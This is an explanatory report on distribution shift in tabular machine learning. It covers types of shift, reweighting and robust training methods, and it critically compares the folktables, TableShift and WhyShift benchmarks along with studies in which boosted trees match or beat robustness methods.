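# Benchmarks of distribution shift in tabular data across states, hospitals and years

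## What distribution shift means for tables of records

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a predictive model is trained on and the data it is later applied to. It can arise when a bank fits a model to past loan applicants and uses it on next year's, or when a hospital installs a sepsis alarm that a vendor built from other hospitals' records. Models often lose accuracy when the data shifts. Researchers at first studied this loss mainly in photographs and text, and benchmarks for tables, such as TableShift and WhyShift, came later.

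Tabular data is data in rows and named columns. In a census table, each row describes one person, and the columns hold attributes such as age, schooling, occupation and weekly hours. One column is the outcome, $y$, which the model has to predict. Here the outcome is always yes or no, such as whether income exceeds 50,000 dollars. The other columns are the features, $x$. A distribution describes how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. The model's training rows come from the source distribution, $P$, and the rows it is used on come from the target distribution, $Q$.

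### Two factorings of one table

Any such distribution splits into a product, and it does so in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

The first product combines how common each kind of row is with the chance of the outcome for a row of that kind. The second combines how common the outcome is with a description of the people who have it and the people who don't. Both hold for every table, but which is more useful depends on the direction of causation. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of how to estimate class frequencies under shift, pairs the first with problems in which the features cause the outcome, and the second with problems in which the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms.

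An X shift, often called covariate shift, is a change in $p(x)$, for example when the target state has more retired people or more farmers. A Y|X shift, also called concept shift or conditional shift, is a change in $p(y\mid x)$, so that people with the same recorded age, schooling and job have a different chance of the outcome. Label shift is a change in $p(y)$, the overall frequency of the outcome. It is not a separate term in the first factoring, because $p(y)$ is the average of $p(y\mid x)$ over all the rows, $\sum_x p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, and a change in either factor can change it.

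Take an invented hospital that wants to predict readmission and records nothing but whether a patient is over 75.

| Population | Share over 75 | Readmitted, over 75 | Readmitted, younger | Readmitted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Target A | 80% | 30% | 10% | 26% |
| Target B | 50% | 42% | 10% | 26% |
| Target C | 80% | 22.5% | 10% | 20% |

Target A has only an X shift and Target B has only a Y|X shift, but the label shift is the same six points in both. In Target C, the two shifts cancel in the overall rate, so an analyst who checked only that rate would conclude that nothing had changed.

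Many writers use "label shift" more strictly, for the case where $p(y)$ changes while $p(x\mid y)$ stays fixed. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines it that way and recommends assuming a fixed $p(x\mid y)$ for diagnosis, since diseases cause symptoms. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, apply the term to any change in $p(y)$ and admit in a footnote that this stretches it slightly. This report also uses the term for any change in $p(y)$, whatever the cause.

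Strict label shift also produces a Y|X shift, which is easy to overlook. Suppose 80% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people have a fever, everywhere and always. Where 10% of the population carries the infection, a feverish patient has it with probability 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 0.47. Where 30% carry it, the probability is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or 0.77. The fever rates among infected and uninfected people are the same in both places, but $p(y\mid x)$ differs greatly. $p(x)$ differs too, because more people have a fever where the infection is more common. *ELSA* (2023), which presents a method for adapting models to strict label shift, uses a similar example in which people who take no precautions are more likely to have the infection than people with the same symptoms who take precautions.

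### Why the kind of shift matters

Under a pure X shift, the source rows still have the right conditional probabilities but appear in the wrong proportions. A developer can correct the proportions by giving each row the weight $q(x)/p(x)$, the ratio of its frequency in the target to its frequency in the source. For Target A, that means counting each older patient 1.6 times and each younger one 0.4 times. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) credits this correction, called importance weighting, to work by Shimodaira in 2000 and by Sugiyama and colleagues in 2007. For Target B, every weight equals 1, so reweighting does not change the model.

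Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs differ and try importance weighting, with little success. The two hospitals turn out to use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

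Detecting a pure Y|X shift requires outcomes from the target, because the features alone cannot reveal it. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of warning signals for pretrained tabular models, tests this directly by permuting the class labels of the evaluation rows and leaving the features unchanged. Accuracy collapsed, but the detector scored no better than it did with no shift. The one visible exception was a dataset whose sampling procedure had slightly disturbed the features as a side effect.

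Y|X shift is also undefined for people in the target whose combination of features never occurs in the source, because the source has no $p(y\mid x)$ for them. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the two distributions only over feature values that are reasonably common in both. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the existing notion of Y|X shift as ill-defined in such cases and offers a replacement.

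### Photographs and tables

A person who labels a photograph usually has only the photograph to go on, so whatever determined the label is in the pixels, and the same picture gets the same label in any country or year. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore argue in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, which introduced WhyShift, that Y|X shifts are unlikely in computer vision unless the labelling is very noisy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) similarly observe in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that in six of seven image datasets, each covering several domains, moving to another domain changes the pictures but probably not the correct label for a given picture. The exception is an artificial set of coloured digits.

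Photographs resist changes in $p(y\mid x)$ because they reveal so much about the label, even when the label causes the image. Tables often reveal much less. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) points out that a handwritten 7 exists because someone intended to write a 7. In problems of this type, $p(y\mid x)$ generally changes when $p(y)$ does, as it did with the fever. But fever is weak evidence of infection, whereas a legible 7 leaves almost no doubt about the label. *Dive into Deep Learning* covers the limiting case, in which the input completely determines the label and $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same however common sevens become.

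A census table leaves out most of what determines a person's income, and a hospital table leaves out diet, housing and much of the patient's history. The conference tutorial *Modeling and Exploiting Data Heterogeneity under Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) illustrated the problem with the average rent of a one-bedroom flat, which was 3,075 dollars in Manhattan and 1,050 in Pittsburgh. If a table has no column for location, two flats can match in every column and still differ in rent. Missing columns can cause a Y|X shift, and so can changes in measurement error or people's behaviour (Cai and colleagues) and changes in what the outcome column means (Butler and colleagues). For example, when clinicians replaced the Sepsis-2 criteria with Sepsis-3, they changed which patients count as having sepsis.

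That last mechanism can affect images too. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of chest X-rays. After 2020, radiologists might attribute certain hazy patterns to COVID-19 pneumonia that they would earlier have attributed to bacteria. Images and tables differ in degree, and Liu and Wang's group conjecture that tables are affected more because of missing features.

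### A hidden cause: the fluency example

An omitted column can produce a Y|X shift. Suppose graduates everywhere have a 0.7 probability of earning more than some threshold if they are fluent in the main language of business, and a 0.3 probability if they are not. The table records their degree but not their fluency.

In the source, 90% of graduates are fluent. The rate that an analyst sees among graduates is

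$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66,$$

and the best prediction for a graduate is "above the threshold". In the target only 30% are fluent, which gives

$$0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42,$$

and now the best prediction is "below". The answer has flipped although no individual mechanism changed: a fluent graduate has the same prospects in both places, and so does a graduate who is not fluent. In general, with $u$ for the hidden variable,

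$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_u p(y\mid x,u)\,p(u\mid x),$$

and a change in the second factor under the sum is enough. Butler and colleagues describe the same thing for hidden variables that influence both features and outcome, where a change in the hidden variable alone can alter $p(x)$, $p(y)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ together.

More source data would not help here. A million extra graduates from the source would only pin down 0.66 more precisely. A compromise does not help much either, because every step towards the right answer for the target costs accuracy in the source. Recording fluency would solve the problem outright. A model with that column predicts "above" for fluent graduates and "below" for the others, and is right 70% of the time in both places. The change in fluency would then count as an X shift, since fluency would be one of the features. Whether a given difference between two populations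 is an X shift or a Y|X shift thus depends partly on which columns the table happens to have. (The example simplifies a real one. Liu and Wang's group studied an income model that moves from California to Puerto Rico, and the standard table has no column for proficiency in English.)

### Measuring the loss

ID accuracy (for in-distribution) is the share of correct predictions on source rows that the model did not see in training. OOD accuracy (out-of-distribution) is the same share on rows from the target. Gardner and colleagues define the shift gap as the difference,

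$$\Delta_{\text{Acc}} = \text{OOD accuracy} - \text{ID accuracy},$$

so a negative number is a loss. For graduates in the fluency example, a model that has learned to predict "above" has an ID accuracy of 66%, an OOD accuracy of 42% and a shift gap of −24 points.

A model that does badly everywhere can have a small gap. A coin toss, for example, is right half the time in both places and has no gap at all. A model can also have a large gap and still be the right one for the target. In the invented hospital, the best yes-or-no prediction for every patient is "no readmission", which is right for 80% of source patients and 74% of those in Targets A and B. The gap is −6 points, but no other rule based on age would do better in either target. Even the Y|X shift in Target B doesn't change the best prediction, because 42% is still below one half.

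Liu and Wang's group use a second measure that distinguishes these cases. Relative regret is the source model's error rate on the target, divided by the lowest error rate that any model of the same type could reach there, minus 1. For the hospital it is zero. For the graduates it is 0.58/0.42 − 1, or about 0.38, so the old model makes about 38% more mistakes than the best model of the same type would.

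### How boosted trees work

Gradient-boosted decision trees are a standard method for tables, and XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known libraries for them. A decision tree splits rows on one column at a time (degree or no degree, then more or fewer than 35 hours a week) and predicts the same number for every row in the same final branch. A boosted model adds up the predictions of many such trees, each only a few levels deep.

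Take ten people, four of whom earn above the threshold. Five of the ten have a degree, and three of those five are high earners. The algorithm starts with the same prediction for everyone, the average of 0.4. It then computes the errors: +0.6 for each high earner and −0.4 for each of the others. Next it fits a shallow tree to these errors instead of to the outcomes. It tries each column and each possible cut-off, and keeps the split that leaves the errors within each branch most alike. If that split is the degree, the average error is +0.2 among graduates and −0.2 among the rest. The algorithm adds a fraction of this correction, perhaps a tenth, which moves the predictions to 0.42 and 0.38. Then it computes the remaining errors and fits another tree to those, often for hundreds of rounds. In symbols,

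$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \eta\, h_m(x),$$

where $h_m$ is the new tree and $\eta$ the fraction. For yes-or-no outcomes the libraries normally do the adding on the scale of log-odds and convert the sum to a probability at the end, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Later trees can pick up what earlier ones missed, for instance that a degree matters more in some occupations than in others. Nothing in the procedure refers to the target.

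### Training for the average, the worst case or several domains

Boosting is one way to carry out empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary aim of machine learning. ERM picks the model $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training rows,

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a penalty for a bad prediction. Every row counts equally, so a kind of person who is rare in the source has little influence on the result.

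Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the average with a worst case. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the objective, which in the notation used here is

$$\min_f \; \sup_{R\,\in\,\mathcal{U}(P)} \; \mathbb{E}_{R}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

$\mathcal{U}(P)$ is a set of distributions near the source, and $R$ is the member on which the model performs worst. The hope is that the real target lies in the set, or is at least no harder for the model than $R$. In the versions that matter for tables, each distribution in the set is a reweighting of the training rows, with weights $q_i$ that sum to 1. The versions differ in which weights they allow.

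CVaR-DRO (conditional value at risk) caps each weight at $1/(\alpha n)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, no row can count more than ten times its usual share, and the worst case is the average loss over the tenth of the rows with the highest loss. Chi-squared DRO instead limits the total departure from equal weights, $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (nq_i-1)^2 \le \rho$, so a larger $\rho$ admits more distant distributions. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) sets out a form of group DRO in which the developer must first divide the rows into groups, by state or sex for example. This method allows any mixture of the groups, but the worst mixture always puts all its weight on a single group, so the method minimizes the highest average loss of any group.

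Choosing the set is the hard part, as the graduates example shows. To turn the source rate of 0.66 into the target's 0.42 by reweighting, chi-squared DRO needs a $\rho$ of about 0.13. The same $\rho$ also allows a place where 90% of graduates earn above the threshold. With the usual logarithmic loss, the safest prediction across that range is a probability of exactly one half, which is useless in either place. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a set that is too general leads to this pessimism, and propose using groups to keep the set realistic.

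Domain generalization methods start from richer data. They require labelled rows from at least two training domains, such as several states or hospitals, and they try to find something that holds in all of them and so, with luck, in an unseen one. They get no rows from the target, not even unlabelled ones. Four methods recur in the tabular benchmarks:

- IRM (invariant risk minimization) learns a representation of the features for which the same linear classifier is the best one in every training domain.
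- DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) learns a representation from which a second, opposing network cannot tell the domains apart.
- CORAL (correlation alignment) matches the means and covariances of the learned features across domains.
- VReX (variance risk extrapolation) adds a penalty for differences in loss between the training domains.

DANN and CORAL make the inputs look alike across domains, which suits an X shift but does not ensure that the inputs relate to the outcome in the same way. IRM targets that relation, but it can succeed only if the recorded columns contain something with a stable link to the outcome. Among the graduates, the columns contain no such link unless another column happens to track fluency.

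## How the benchmarks were built from census, health and credit records

Measuring a shift gap requires records from at least two populations, with the same columns and the same definition of the outcome. Much of the research on fairness in tabular models relied instead on UCI Adult, a single extract from a 1994 US survey that describes 48,842 people in 14 columns. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, counted more than 300 fairness papers that used it and built a software package, folktables, to replace it. TableShift and WhyShift both take census data from the survey that folktables uses and add records from other sources.

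### From UCI Adult to folktables

The UCI Adult task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Ding and colleagues found this threshold an odd choice. The median income in 1994 was 26,000 dollars, and 50,000 was the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Predicting "no" for everyone is therefore right for nearly nine in ten Black people and women. A simple statistical model trained on the data was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, although models more often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

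The UCI file records only whether each person's income is above or below the threshold. To try other thresholds, Ding and colleagues had to find the original survey, which the documentation didn't identify. They searched more than 400 variables in the Current Population Survey and, with two exceptions, accepted a match only if every row of UCI Adult had an exact counterpart. Their reconstruction has 49,531 rows with incomes in dollars. When they moved the threshold, the results of standard fairness experiments changed considerably. Equalizing a model's predictions across groups reduced accuracy much more near 25,000 dollars than near 50,000. The findings of hundreds of papers therefore depended partly on the threshold that the dataset's creators happened to choose in the 1990s.

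Folktables draws on a larger source, the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. The law requires them to answer. The package downloads the public records and turns them into five prediction tasks. The accuracies in the table are for the whole country in 2018.

| Task | Outcome to predict | People included | Rows | Always the commoner answer | Boosted trees |
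|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Over 16, in work | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Has public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | In employment | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute over 20 minutes | Over 16, employed | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

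Ding and colleagues restricted age and income to make the tasks meaningful. Over 90% of the general population lives at the same address as a year ago, so they limited the mobility task to young adults, who move more. Boosted trees still beat a constant answer by only 2.1 points. When a model improves so little on a constant answer, its accuracy in another state will largely depend on the share of young adults there who stayed at the same address.

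Each task has 255 datasets, one for each of the fifty states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, and any of them can serve as source or target. Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on the income task in one state and tested them in that state and the 49 others. Accuracy could rise or fall in a new state, and so could demographic parity, measured here as the difference between White and Black people in how often the model predicts a high income. When the researchers adjusted each model to remove that difference in the state where it was trained, the difference could reappear in another.

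They call these results unpredictable, and present them as plots without an average or a range. Their exact figures concern differences between states rather than transfers. One correction method reduced the parity difference by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others, and another cost less than 1% of accuracy in some states and nearly 5% in others. In a related experiment, a single model for the whole country reached 81.7% accuracy, while separate models for each state reached 82.8% between them, although each had far less data to learn from. ACSIncome records where people were born but not where they live, so the national model had to apply one rule to New York and Mississippi alike. This suggests that the relation between the columns and income differs from state to state, but the evidence is not strong. The models consisted of only five trees each, and fifty small models can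 fit more detail than one. (Ding and colleagues also tested models on later years, where fairness measures were steadier than accuracy.)

### The fifteen tasks of TableShift

Folktables contains only census data, and its designers left it to users to pick a source and a target. Gardner and colleagues wanted a fixed set of shifts from several fields, and assembled fifteen tasks from ten sources:

- The American Community Survey supplies four tasks.
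- Two large health surveys supply three. One is a telephone survey of more than 400,000 US adults a year, and the other combines interviews with laboratory tests.
- Hospital records supply four. Two tasks use intensive-care records from a single hospital in Boston, the sepsis task uses intensive-care records from two hospitals, and the readmission task uses ten years of diabetic patients' stays at 130 US facilities.
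- Credit records supply one, from anonymized files that the scoring company FICO released on applicants for home equity lines of credit (HELOC), which are loans secured on a house.
- An election survey, federal statistics on colleges and the logs of ASSISTments, an online tutoring platform, supply one each.

A dataset had to be public, documented and real, with features of mixed types, at least 1,000 rows and a yes-or-no outcome. It also had to show a statistically significant shift gap when the researchers trained well-tuned standard models on it. The table gives that gap for XGBoost or LightGBM, whichever did better on source rows set aside for validation. It also gives the rate of the outcome in the source and target data.

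| Task and outcome | Target | Outcome rate, source → target | Shift gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments: next answer correct | Ten schools | 69.5% → 43.7% | −34.49 |
| HELOC: seriously late payment | Applicants with a poor outside risk score | 25.5% → 56.9% | −22.58 |
| Public health insurance: covered | People with disabilities | 22.4% → 63.6% | −14.46 |
| College Scorecard: low completion rate | Six types of institution | 12.7% → 31.1% | −11.16 |
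| ICU mortality: death in hospital | Medicare and Medicaid patients | 8.5% → 12.4% | −6.30 |
| Sepsis: onset within six hours | Patients over 47 hours into their stay | 1.2% → 7.5% | −6.05 |
| Readmission: within 30 days | Patients admitted through the emergency room | 41.6% → 49.4% | −5.94 |
| Childhood lead: high blood level | Children in poor households | 2.9% → 8.0% | −5.12 |
| Diabetes: ever diagnosed | Everyone except non-Hispanic White people | 12.7% → 17.4% | −4.48 |
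| Hypertension: ever diagnosed | Overweight and obese people | 40.2% → 58.4% | −4.36 |
| ICU stay: longer than three days | Medicare patients | 39.8% → 45.6% | −3.39 |
| Voting: voted for president | The South | 80.4% → 75.4% | −2.58 |
| Food stamps: received in past year | East South Central region | 19.1% → 22.0% | −2.39 |
| Unemployment: out of work | People without a high-school education | 3.4% → 5.2% | −1.28 |
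| Income: above $56,000 | New England | 32.1% → 39.8% | −1.25 |

Gardner and colleagues build the food stamps task from the census survey's records of individuals. They keep adults aged 18 to 62 with incomes below 30,000 dollars and at least one child in the household, because a screening tool would be used on these people. The outcome is whether the household received food stamps in the past year. Software then converts each column to a standard form, for example by turning categories into numbers and filling in missing values.

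States run their own food stamp programmes, so geography is a natural way to split the data. The survey divides the country into ten regions, one of which is Puerto Rico. When no region or other value is an obvious target, as here, Gardner and colleagues hold out each value of the splitting variable in turn, train on the rest and keep the split that lowers the boosted trees' accuracy the most. The food stamps target is East South Central (Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee). The source has 786,273 rows, of which 629,018 are for training and about 78,600 each for validation and for measuring ID accuracy. The target has 54,309 rows, most of them for measuring OOD accuracy. XGBoost scored 84.4% in the source and 82.0% in the target.

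The package carries out these steps with a few lines of code, which is useful because the raw files can be unwieldy. The sepsis data alone comes in more than 40,000 files. Gardner and colleagues don't redistribute any records, and users have to apply for access to the intensive-care data used in three of the tasks.

### What the selection of tasks does to the gaps

TableShift cannot be used to estimate how often a change of population harms a model, because it excludes changes that did no harm. Suppose each of ten regions is held out in turn, and a model trained on the other nine loses 2.4 points in one held-out region, gains 2.4 in another and breaks even on average over all ten. Under the rule for choosing a split, this would enter the benchmark as a task with a gap of −2.4. The selection is reasonable for a set of test problems, because a robustness method can't show an improvement where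 there is no loss to reduce. But the average gap over the fifteen tasks does not estimate the gap for the average state or hospital.

Selecting tasks for lost accuracy also favours targets where the outcome is harder to guess. In all fifteen tasks, the outcome rate changes in a way that makes giving everyone the same answer less accurate. In the childhood lead task, 2.9% of source children and 8.0% of target children have a high lead level. A rule that answers "no" for every child is therefore right for 97.1% of source children and 92.0% of target children, and every method that Gardner and colleagues tried had exactly those two accuracies. The gap of −5.12 points is just the difference between the two rates, since no model had learned anything about lead that could fail in poorer households. Sepsis is almost the same, with nearly every method scoring 98.8% in the source and about 92.5% in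 the target.

The credit task has a similar problem. Its gap of −22.58 points comes from a LightGBM model that was right for 64.7% of source applicants and 42.1% of target applicants. Predicting "no late payment" for everyone would have scored 74.5% and 43.1%, which is exactly what XGBoost scored. The source test set also has only 278 rows, so the gap is uncertain by several points. Because this is the only credit task in TableShift, the benchmark offers little evidence about lending.

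Two other gaps deserve some caution. The voting gap of −2.58 points has a standard error of 1.6, so it would not pass the usual 5% significance test, despite the stated criterion. The largest gap, for ASSISTments, is based on 1,906 test rows from ten schools. Those schools have about 210 recorded answers each, while the roughly 700 source schools average about 3,800. They may be unusual in other ways too, and a new school that fully adopted the platform might look quite different.

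#### No hospital held out

A reader might expect the four hospital tasks to measure what happens when a model moves to another hospital, but none of them does. The two Boston tasks hold out patients by insurance type, the readmission task holds them out by how they were admitted, and the sepsis task holds them out by how long they have been in intensive care. For sepsis, Gardner and colleagues did try training on one hospital and testing on the other. They found no shift gap for tuned standard models, so they dropped that split. (The original competition also had a third hospital, but its data is not public.)

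That discarded result is the closest thing in TableShift to evidence about moving a model between hospitals. It found no visible gap in accuracy, but the evidence is weak because it covers a single pair of hospitals and an outcome so rare that always predicting "no" is almost unbeatable on accuracy. A model could have become much worse at ranking patients by risk without showing a gap. Studies of real transfers between hospitals, covered in a later section, are a better guide.

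#### Places and personal traits

Only three of the fifteen tasks (income, food stamps and voting) hold out a place, and none holds out a later year. Two hold out institutions, either schools or types of college. Eight hold out people by a trait such as disability, race, education, weight, poverty, insurance or credit score. The other two, readmission and sepsis, hold out patients by the circumstances of their care.

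Splits by trait imitate a real problem in which studies often fail to recruit the people a model is later used on. Gardner and colleagues point out that health research has tended to overrepresent White participants, and that disabled people may be less able to respond to surveys. The splits are an extreme version of this problem, because a survey that underrepresents disabled people still includes some, while the source for the insurance task includes none.

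When a task splits source from target by disability, the kind of shift it can represent depends on whether the table keeps the disability column. If the column stays, no target row has a counterpart in the source, and the Y|X shift between them is undefined. If the developer deletes it, the rows may overlap again, but disability becomes an omitted cause, like fluency in the earlier example, and any effect it has on insurance appears as a Y|X shift. Splits by state don't force this choice, because people with the same age, schooling and job live in every state.

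Liu and colleagues give another reason to split data by place rather than by demographic group. They took five common tabular benchmarks, trained a model on the largest group by race and sex, and tested it on the smallest. In UCI Adult, they trained on White men and tested on non-White women. Relative regret was small in all five, so a model trained on the smaller group would have done little better. It was larger in the shifts they chose for WhyShift, nearly all of which are between places or years. They picked those shifts to cover a wide range of Y|X shifts, so the comparison isn't neutral, but it suggests that a benchmark made only of demographic splits could miss the shifts that an existing model handles worst.

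### WhyShift's states, cities and years

The original WhyShift uses five datasets. Three are the income, mobility and public coverage tasks from folktables. The fourth covers road accidents in 14 US states, and the task is to predict from weather and road conditions whether an accident causes a long delay. The fifth covers taxi rides in New York City, Bogotá, Mexico City and Quito, and the task is to predict whether a ride takes more than 30 minutes.

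From these, Liu and colleagues made 22 settings, each with one source and up to 50 targets. Twelve use one of the census tasks, with a single state as the source and every other state and Puerto Rico as targets. Four use accidents in one state as the source, and two use taxi rides in one city. Another two use public coverage in New York or California, with 2010 as the source and 2014, 2017 and 2021 as targets. The last two are artificial. The researchers wanted clear examples of X shift and found few in the natural data, so they resampled Californians to make the source mostly young people and the target mostly older people.

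Most of the paper's figures show seven pairs, one target from each of seven settings. The gaps are for XGBoost.

| Outcome | Source | Target | Shift gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe accident | California | Oregon | −21.6 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | −16.5 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City | Bogotá | −16.1 |
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger Californians | Mostly older Californians | −11.2 |
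| Income above $50,000 | California | Puerto Rico | −10.3 |
| Same address a year ago | Mississippi | Hawaii | −8.3 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | −6.4 |

The 50,000-dollar threshold, which Folktables kept so that ACSIncome could stand in for UCI Adult, is a problem again when a model trained on California is tested on Puerto Rico. In the data, 59% of working Californians earn no more than 50,000 dollars, compared with 89% in Puerto Rico. The California model is right for about 72% of people in Puerto Rico, while a rule that answers "no" for everyone would be right for 89%. Unlike the childhood lead gap, this loss cannot come from the change in the outcome rate alone, because that change makes a constant answer more accurate. The model predicts high incomes for many people in Puerto Rico who would have had them in California.

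The seven pairs are illustrations, and nobody should read them as typical. The full settings are more informative about how common losses are, because they include every available target. For each source, Liu and colleagues list the number of targets in which XGBoost lost more than 5 points. Added up over the twelve census settings, that happened in 283 of 600 transfers, or 47%. The number varies greatly with the task and the source:

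| Task | Targets with a loss above 5 points, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Income | South Dakota 9, California 14, Massachusetts 22, Connecticut 24 |
| Mobility | California 17, Pennsylvania 17, New York 31, Mississippi 34 |
| Public coverage | Indiana 13, Florida 29, Texas 34, Nebraska 39 |

These counts give a rough measure of what Ding and colleagues called unpredictable. By this measure, a model from South Dakota is usually safe to use in another state for the income task, while a model from Nebraska usually isn't for public coverage. The researchers chose the twelve source states, so 47% isn't an estimate for two states picked at random. But they did not filter the target states by loss, so this is a better indication of frequency than anything in TableShift.

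According to the paper's appendix, the featured settings other than the artificial one contain 169 source-target pairs: 50 targets for each of three census tasks, 13 for accidents, 3 cities and 3 later years. The main text describes all 169 as having a loss above 8 points, but only some do. The percentages that the paper gives for large losses apply to that smaller group.

The same researchers have since revised the paper under a new title, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The August 2025 version has 8 datasets instead of 5, 45 methods instead of 22, and 172 pairs. If the researchers still count pairs the same way, the three new datasets add only three pairs, and the census tasks continue to dominate.

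WhyShift's main limitation is its reliance on one American survey, which supplies 16 of the 22 settings in the original version. None of the 22 uses health or credit records, although the public coverage task concerns health insurance. Each setting also has only one source domain, so WhyShift can't test domain generalization methods, whereas ten of TableShift's tasks can.

The number of sources may also help explain why the two benchmarks give such different impressions. TableShift's income model trains on nine regions and loses 1.25 points in New England, while WhyShift's trains on California alone and loses 10.3 in Puerto Rico. The thresholds and targets differ too, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but training data from most of the country probably includes people in circumstances similar to those in the held-out region.

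### When the columns themselves change

Folktables, TableShift and WhyShift all change the rows and keep the columns fixed. In practice, columns can also be added or disappear, for instance when a second hospital doesn't run one of the laboratory tests that the model uses. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) call this a feature shift, and their *TabFSBench* is the first benchmark for it. They test four types of tabular model in four such scenarios, and include large language models in the comparison.

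A feature shift is easier to notice than a Y|X shift, because the operator can see that a column is missing before the model makes any predictions, but it can do similar damage. In the fluency example, a feature shift would occur if the source table recorded fluency and the target table did not, so that a model trained to use the column no longer had it. Cheng and colleagues found that most tabular models perform poorly under such changes, and that the drop in performance grows roughly in proportion to the importance of the affected columns. Models that performed better with the original columns also tended to perform better after the change.

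## Trials of boosted trees against robustness methods

Researchers developed DRO and domain generalization to reduce the kind of loss that TableShift and WhyShift measure. In 2022 and 2023, four large studies compared such methods with ordinary training on tabular data. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) examined accuracy for demographic groups within one population. The same researchers then ran 19 methods on TableShift, and Liu and colleagues ran 22 on WhyShift. *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) used data from ships and weather stations. The first three studies included boosted trees, which usually did at least as well as the robustness methods. Wild-Tab did not include them, but it found that ordinary training of a neural network was competitive with nine alternatives.

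The studies differ in how much the researchers tuned each method and how they picked a final model. A configuration is one choice of the settings fixed before training, such as the number and depth of the trees.

| Study | Methods | Tuning | Rule for choosing a model | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues (2022) | 17 | Large grids, over 340,000 configurations in all | None for the main results, which compare all configurations | Overall and worst-group accuracy |
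| TableShift (2023) | 19 | 100 trials per method and task | Accuracy on source validation rows | ID and OOD accuracy |
| WhyShift (2023 version) | 22 | 200 configurations per method and source-target pair | Accuracy on source validation rows | OOD accuracy |
| Wild-Tab (2023) | 10 | 20 random configurations, each run three times | Error on shifted validation rows | Mean absolute error |

### Demographic groups within one population

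The eight datasets in the 2022 study range in size from 1,000 German credit applicants to 499,350 people in a census income task. The others cover public health insurance, UCI Adult, diabetes, crime rates, reoffending and students at risk of poor grades. Gardner and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups by two yes-or-no attributes, usually race and sex. They measured robustness mainly by worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy in the group where it is lowest.

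Four of the 17 methods are tree ensembles: XGBoost, LightGBM, a basic gradient boosting machine, and random forests, which average many independently grown trees. Seven are designed for robustness, including CVaR-DRO, chi-squared DRO and group DRO. Three are designed for fairness, by altering the data before training, constraining the training or adjusting the predictions afterwards. The rest are logistic regression, support vector machines and a plain neural network.

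Trees matched or beat the specialized methods on every dataset. When each method used its most accurate configuration, no other method had significantly better worst-group accuracy than the trees. On three of the four largest datasets (income, public coverage and student grades), XGBoost was significantly better than the DRO methods both overall and in the worst group. With some hyperparameter settings, an outlier-resistant form of CVaR-DRO on UCI Adult and a fairness constraint on the crime data reached higher worst-group accuracy than any tree model, but neither difference was statistically significant, and both methods had somewhat lower overall accuracy. The result is surprising because group DRO, unlike ordinary boosting, minimizes the highest loss of any group.

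The robust methods were also sensitive to the rule for choosing a configuration. Some researchers pick the one with the lowest CVaR, the average loss over the worst-predicted rows. When Gardner and colleagues did this, worst-group accuracy fell significantly for chi-squared DRO and group DRO but stayed close to its best level for trees. CVaR and accuracy can rank models differently. Suppose one model gives everyone a probability of one half, and another is 90% confident in every prediction and right 80% of the time. With logarithmic loss, the average over the worst tenth of the rows is 0.69 for the first model and 2.30 for the second, so choosing by CVaR would select the first, even though it is no better than a coin toss.

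XGBoost also trained much faster. On the census income data, 12,000 training runs of XGBoost took one CPU-day, and 3,250 runs of chi-squared DRO took 58 GPU-days. That is about 7 seconds a run against 26 minutes, on different hardware. XGBoost also had nearly four times as many attempts, which is an advantage when a study compares the best results from each grid. The advantage is probably small, because trees were less sensitive to their settings than the other methods.

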